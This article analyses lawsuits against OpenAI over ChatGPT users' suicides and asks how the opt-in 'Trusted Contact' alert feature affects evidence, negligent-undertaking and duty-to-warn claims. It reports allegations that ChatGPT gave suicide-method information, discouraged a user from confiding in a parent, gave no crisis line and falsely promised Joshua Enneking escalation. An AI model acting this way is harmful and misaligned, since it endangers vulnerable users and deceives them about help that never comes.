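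In a related federal case, OpenAI is being sued by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His mother's estate is suing in state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to give way to the state courts because the two cases were "substantially similar", according to MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing US product lability claims* (2026). Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal claims, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. His ruling allowed the estate to sue in federal court but did not decide whether ChatGPT had any part in the deaths. The choice of court matters for Trusted Contact because federal and California judges follow different rules on safety measures introduced later.

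### Can families use the feature as evidence?

Juries in California negligence cases usually don't hear about safety measures the defendant added after the harm. Under section 1151 of the state's Evidence Code, a plaintiff can't prove negligence or other "culpable conduct" by showing that the defendant later took a precaution that would have made the harm less likely. Without this rule, a shopkeeper might not fix a broken stair after a customer fell on it, for fear that the repair would look like an admission of fault.

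California allows evidence of a later fix in strict liability cases. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured in an accident blamed the vehicle's aluminium gearbox. The manufacturer later switched to malleable iron, and the California Supreme Court held that the jury could hear about the change. The court reasoned that "culpable conduct" implies fault, which strict liability doesn't require. It also doubted that a mass manufacturer would leave a defect in place just to keep evidence from one plaintiff, because more people would be injured and sue.

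The Raines and many other plaintiffs claim both that ChatGPT had a defective design and that OpenAI was careless. A jury could therefore hear about Trusted Contact and have to consider it for the first claim but ignore it for the second. Judges regularly give instructions like this, but this one would be hard to follow for jurors who have just learned that OpenAI now does what the plaintiffs say it should have done.

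If OpenAI persuades the courts that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims fail and section 1151 applies to most of the remaining claims. The plaintiffs could still bring up the feature for other purposes. For example, if an OpenAI witness testified that the company had no practical way to alert anyone in 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyers could use Trusted Contact to contradict that testimony.

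Federal judges apply a stricter rule. Since 1997, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has barred plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove a product defect, as well as negligence. It has exceptions, including for disputes over whether a precaution was feasible. So Soelberg's estate could have a harder time than his mother's estate showing jurors the Trusted Contact feature, if either wanted to use it as evidence.

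The feature also fits some deaths much better than others.

| User | Age and date of death | Closest later measure | What the family would have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16, April 2025 | Parental alerts, September 2025 | Why he and his parents would have linked accounts |
| Zane Shamblin | 23, July 2025 | Trusted Contact | Why he would have named someone while avoiding his parents |
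| Joshua Enneking | 26, August 2025 | Trusted Contact | Why he would have enrolled before the crisis |
| Austin Gordon | 40, autumn 2025 | Trusted Contact | Why he would have enrolled before the crisis |

Because Trusted Contact is opt-in, it is weaker evidence that an alert would have saved someone. Jurors would have to believe that the user would have found the setting, named a contact and got the contact's agreement. The plaintiffs could answer that their proposed safer design is an alert for everyone, and that Trusted Contact only shows that the technology works. *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) also gives them some help, because the California Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

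Gordon's mother could also use a statement OpenAI made before he died. The company wrote on 26 August 2025 that it was considering an opt-in contact, and Gordon died that autumn. Section 1151 covers steps taken after the event, so it shouldn't keep out this earlier statement. His mother could argue that OpenAI had already thought of the precaution but hadn't yet built it. OpenAI could reply that a careful company needs time to design such a feature, which is reasonable for the first few weeks but less so as the months pass.

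### Could OpenAI be liable for a failed alert?

People generally have no legal duty to rescue a stranger, but anyone who starts to help must do it with reasonable care. Someone who helps carelessly can be sued for negligent undertaking. The plaintiff must show that the defendant took on a task meant to protect somebody, did it carelessly, and so contributed to physical harm. The plaintiff must also show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over a duty someone else owed, or that somebody relied on the help and was harmed as a result.

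Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025, makes this claim in a suit against Sam Altman alone, dated 1 July 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had safety teams to test GPT-4o, that Altman "voluntarily assumed leadership" of their work to beat a competitor's launch by a day, and that he cut the testing to a matter of days. Lines argues that in doing so, Altman took over a duty OpenAI owed its customers and made those customers less safe.

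This is an inventive way to make a chief executive personally liable, but directing product launches is a large part of a chief executive's job, so OpenAI can say that Altman took on nothing extra. Lines alleges only "on information and belief" that Altman wasn't expected to lead the safety work. Lines's lawyers also seem to have reused text from another case, because one paragraph of the claim refers to "Sam's death". They may have meant Samuel Nelson, a student whose parents had sued in May.

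Lines doesn't argue that he relied on the tests, which he presumably knew nothing about. With Trusted Contact, reliance would be the strongest argument. Suppose a woman names her sister as her contact. The sister used to ring every evening, but she stops because she expects OpenAI to tell her if something is wrong. One night the system flags a conversation. ChatGPT tells the woman that her sister may get a message, and she waits, but no reviewer opens the case for six hours.

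OpenAI would have taken on a protective task and missed its own target of under an hour, and both sisters would have relied on OpenAI to do it. If the woman died, her family would still have to prove that taking six hours was careless and that a faster message would probably have saved her. But they would have a much stronger claim than the family of a man who never enrolled, since OpenAI had promised him nothing.

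California courts limit this kind of duty to the task the defendant took on, so it matters that OpenAI says only that it "may" notify a contact. Jurors might still give more weight to what ChatGPT told the woman that night than to a help page she had never opened.

### Does OpenAI have to warn relatives?

California's duty to warn concerns danger to other people. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them.

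Two years later the parents of Tammy Bellah, who had died by suicide, asked an appeal court to extend that duty. They said her psychiatrist had known she was at risk and should have told them. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978) the court refused, because it thought psychiatrists should have to break confidentiality only when a patient threatens violence against others. It accepted that a psychiatrist must take reasonable steps to keep a suicidal patient safe, but the Bellahs had sued too late to benefit.

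The California Supreme Court went further in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), holding that counsellors who aren't therapists have no general duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help. Kenneth Nally, 24, had received counselling from pastors at his church. While he was in hospital after a suicide attempt, he told two of them separately that he was sorry it had failed. Neither passed this on, and he killed himself weeks later. The court distinguished such counsellors from hospitals, which have a patient in their care, and worried that liability would discourage people from offering counselling.

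OpenAI can make good use of both decisions. ChatGPT isn't a licensed therapist, and a duty to act on every suicidal remark might lead AI companies to stop their chatbots from discussing suicide. It is also hard to see why a company that had never met a user would have to warn his parents when a psychiatrist who had examined Tammy Bellah didn't have to warn hers.

But the pastors are an imperfect comparison, because OpenAI uses automated monitoring to score the words of a very large number of paying customers for signs of self-harm, and the pastors didn't do this with Nally. The families also allege that ChatGPT made things worse, for example by giving information about methods or discouraging someone from confiding in a parent. A person who creates a danger can be liable for it without any special duty to rescue. So the main design claims don't depend on a duty to warn relatives, even if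 the complaint that nobody received an alert does.

*Bellah* distinguishes a psychiatrist's duty to a patient from his duty to the patient's parents. Joshua Enneking's mother could also argue that OpenAI owed reasonable care to Joshua himself, and that contacting someone was one way to provide it. She would still have to explain why a chatbot company resembles a psychiatrist more than a pastor.

OpenAI has already disputed a duty to warn in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The woman suing alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, saying it couldn't have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

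In some of the suicide cases, users allegedly described their plans in detail, so the argument about knowledge would be harder to make. The argument about duty might be easier, at least in California, because *Tarasoff* protects potential victims of violence and *Bellah* declined to do the same for relatives. That distinction favors the families of the Tumbler Ridge victims. Michigan Public (2026) reported that they have filed seven federal suits in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting a user it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning".

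Courts can also act quickly when a particular person is in danger. In April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the suspended account of Jane Doe's alleged stalker locked until 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Doe could ask for help because she knew about the danger, but a suicidal user's relatives often know too little to do so.

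### What newer lawsuits say about Trusted Contact

The suits filed since 7 May 2026 seem to contain almost nothing about the feature, and many concern harm it would not have addressed.

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiff | Subject | Fit with Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Parents of Samuel Nelson, 19 | Accidental drug death | Poor: not a suicide |
| 1 June | Florida | Deceptive marketing and public danger | Partial |
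| June | A Canadian mother | Daughter's suicide | Good if the daughter was an adult |
| 1 July | Michael Lines, 34 | Suicide attempt during a manic episode | Good |
| October | Parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy | Death allegedly linked to medication advice | Poor: not a suicide |
| 14 October | Father of Mathias Habib, 15 | Suicide | None: too young |
| 14 October | Eight states | Misleading safety claims and children's data | Partial |

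Lines is the plaintiff whose situation best matches the feature. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024, read clinical literature about it and kept up regular treatment, so he might well have named a contact while he was healthy. On the day of his suicide attempt, he wrote to ChatGPT, "I need you to help me." It allegedly answered, "I'm not going anywhere," without giving him a crisis line.

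Yet neither his legal claims nor the orders he seeks mention Trusted Contact. He asks the court to make ChatGPT end conversations about suicide methods, refuse questions about them and display warnings about dependency. He also wants independent audits and safety disclosures in OpenAI's marketing. He says OpenAI had a duty to warn users "and their families", but he means general warnings about the product, which he says would have led his relatives to discourage or monitor his use.

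Florida sued 25 days after Trusted Contact launched. In its complaint, the state criticises ChatGPT's parental controls for being voluntary but doesn't discuss Trusted Contact, which is for adults, alongside them. It also repeats the allegation that ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking it would escalate his case and then didn't. This allegation is a warning for OpenAI about Trusted Contact, because Florida treats a chatbot's unkept promise of help as one of the product's dangers.

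On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI that share large identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states say OpenAI created a false impression of safety through its non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and its app's age ratings. Bernard and Hendrix don't list Trusted Contact among their examples.

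Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four private suits the same day. In the Habib case, the family alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. He died in April 2026, about two weeks before the feature launched, and was three years too young to use it. Coverage of the private suits does not seem to mention any allegations about Trusted Contact, but the complaints themselves may include some.

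The plaintiffs may have good reasons for leaving Trusted Contact out of the complaint. Lines, Nelson and Mathias Habib all came to harm before the feature existed. Mentioning it would also remind a judge that OpenAI has improved its product. The plaintiffs can still introduce the feature later.

### What the law encourages OpenAI to do

These rules give OpenAI reasons to keep Trusted Contact voluntary and to promise little. If OpenAI has no legal duty to warn relatives, each enrolment adds a responsibility it could have avoided. If the feature covered every user, OpenAI could face claims over mistakes with any of the million or more who show signs of suicidal intent each week.

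Consent also protects OpenAI from privacy suits. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action that two ChatGPT users filed in September 2026. They allege that people at outside companies read millions of private conversations without users' agreement. People who set up Trusted Contact tick a consent box first. If OpenAI sent alerts without consent, it would invite similar claims from users who hadn't wanted their relatives to know what the alerts revealed.

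OpenAI also has reasons to show that it offers a safer design. The Shamblins want a court to order reports to emergency contacts, and OpenAI can tell the judge that it has already built a voluntary version. It seems to have made a similar point to state attorneys general. In a statement quoted by ConsumerAffairs, it said its safeguards direct users to "trusted human contacts when appropriate". This could refer to Trusted Contact or just to ChatGPT's suggestions that people talk to a friend. But OpenAI has to avoid overselling its safeguards, because the states are suing it for exaggerating how safe ChatGPT is.

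In cases over deaths after 7 May 2026, section 1151 won't exclude Trusted Contact as evidence, because the feature was introduced before the death. OpenAI could argue that the user had a safety feature and left it off. The family could reply that OpenAI had hidden it in the settings, and NPR's test, in which a new user saw no mention of it, would support them. OpenAI would have a much stronger defence if it had asked every user directly whether they wanted the feature and could show that this user had said no.

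That is a legal reason to offer the feature at sign-up, but enrolling more people would also expose OpenAI to more claims over failed alerts. Whether courts treat ChatGPT as a product or a service may decide which risk matters more. If it is a product, jurors can compare its design with safer ones, and a little-known feature would be a weak defence. That comparison would be less of a threat to OpenAI if ChatGPT is a service, and the company would have more reason to limit what it promises.
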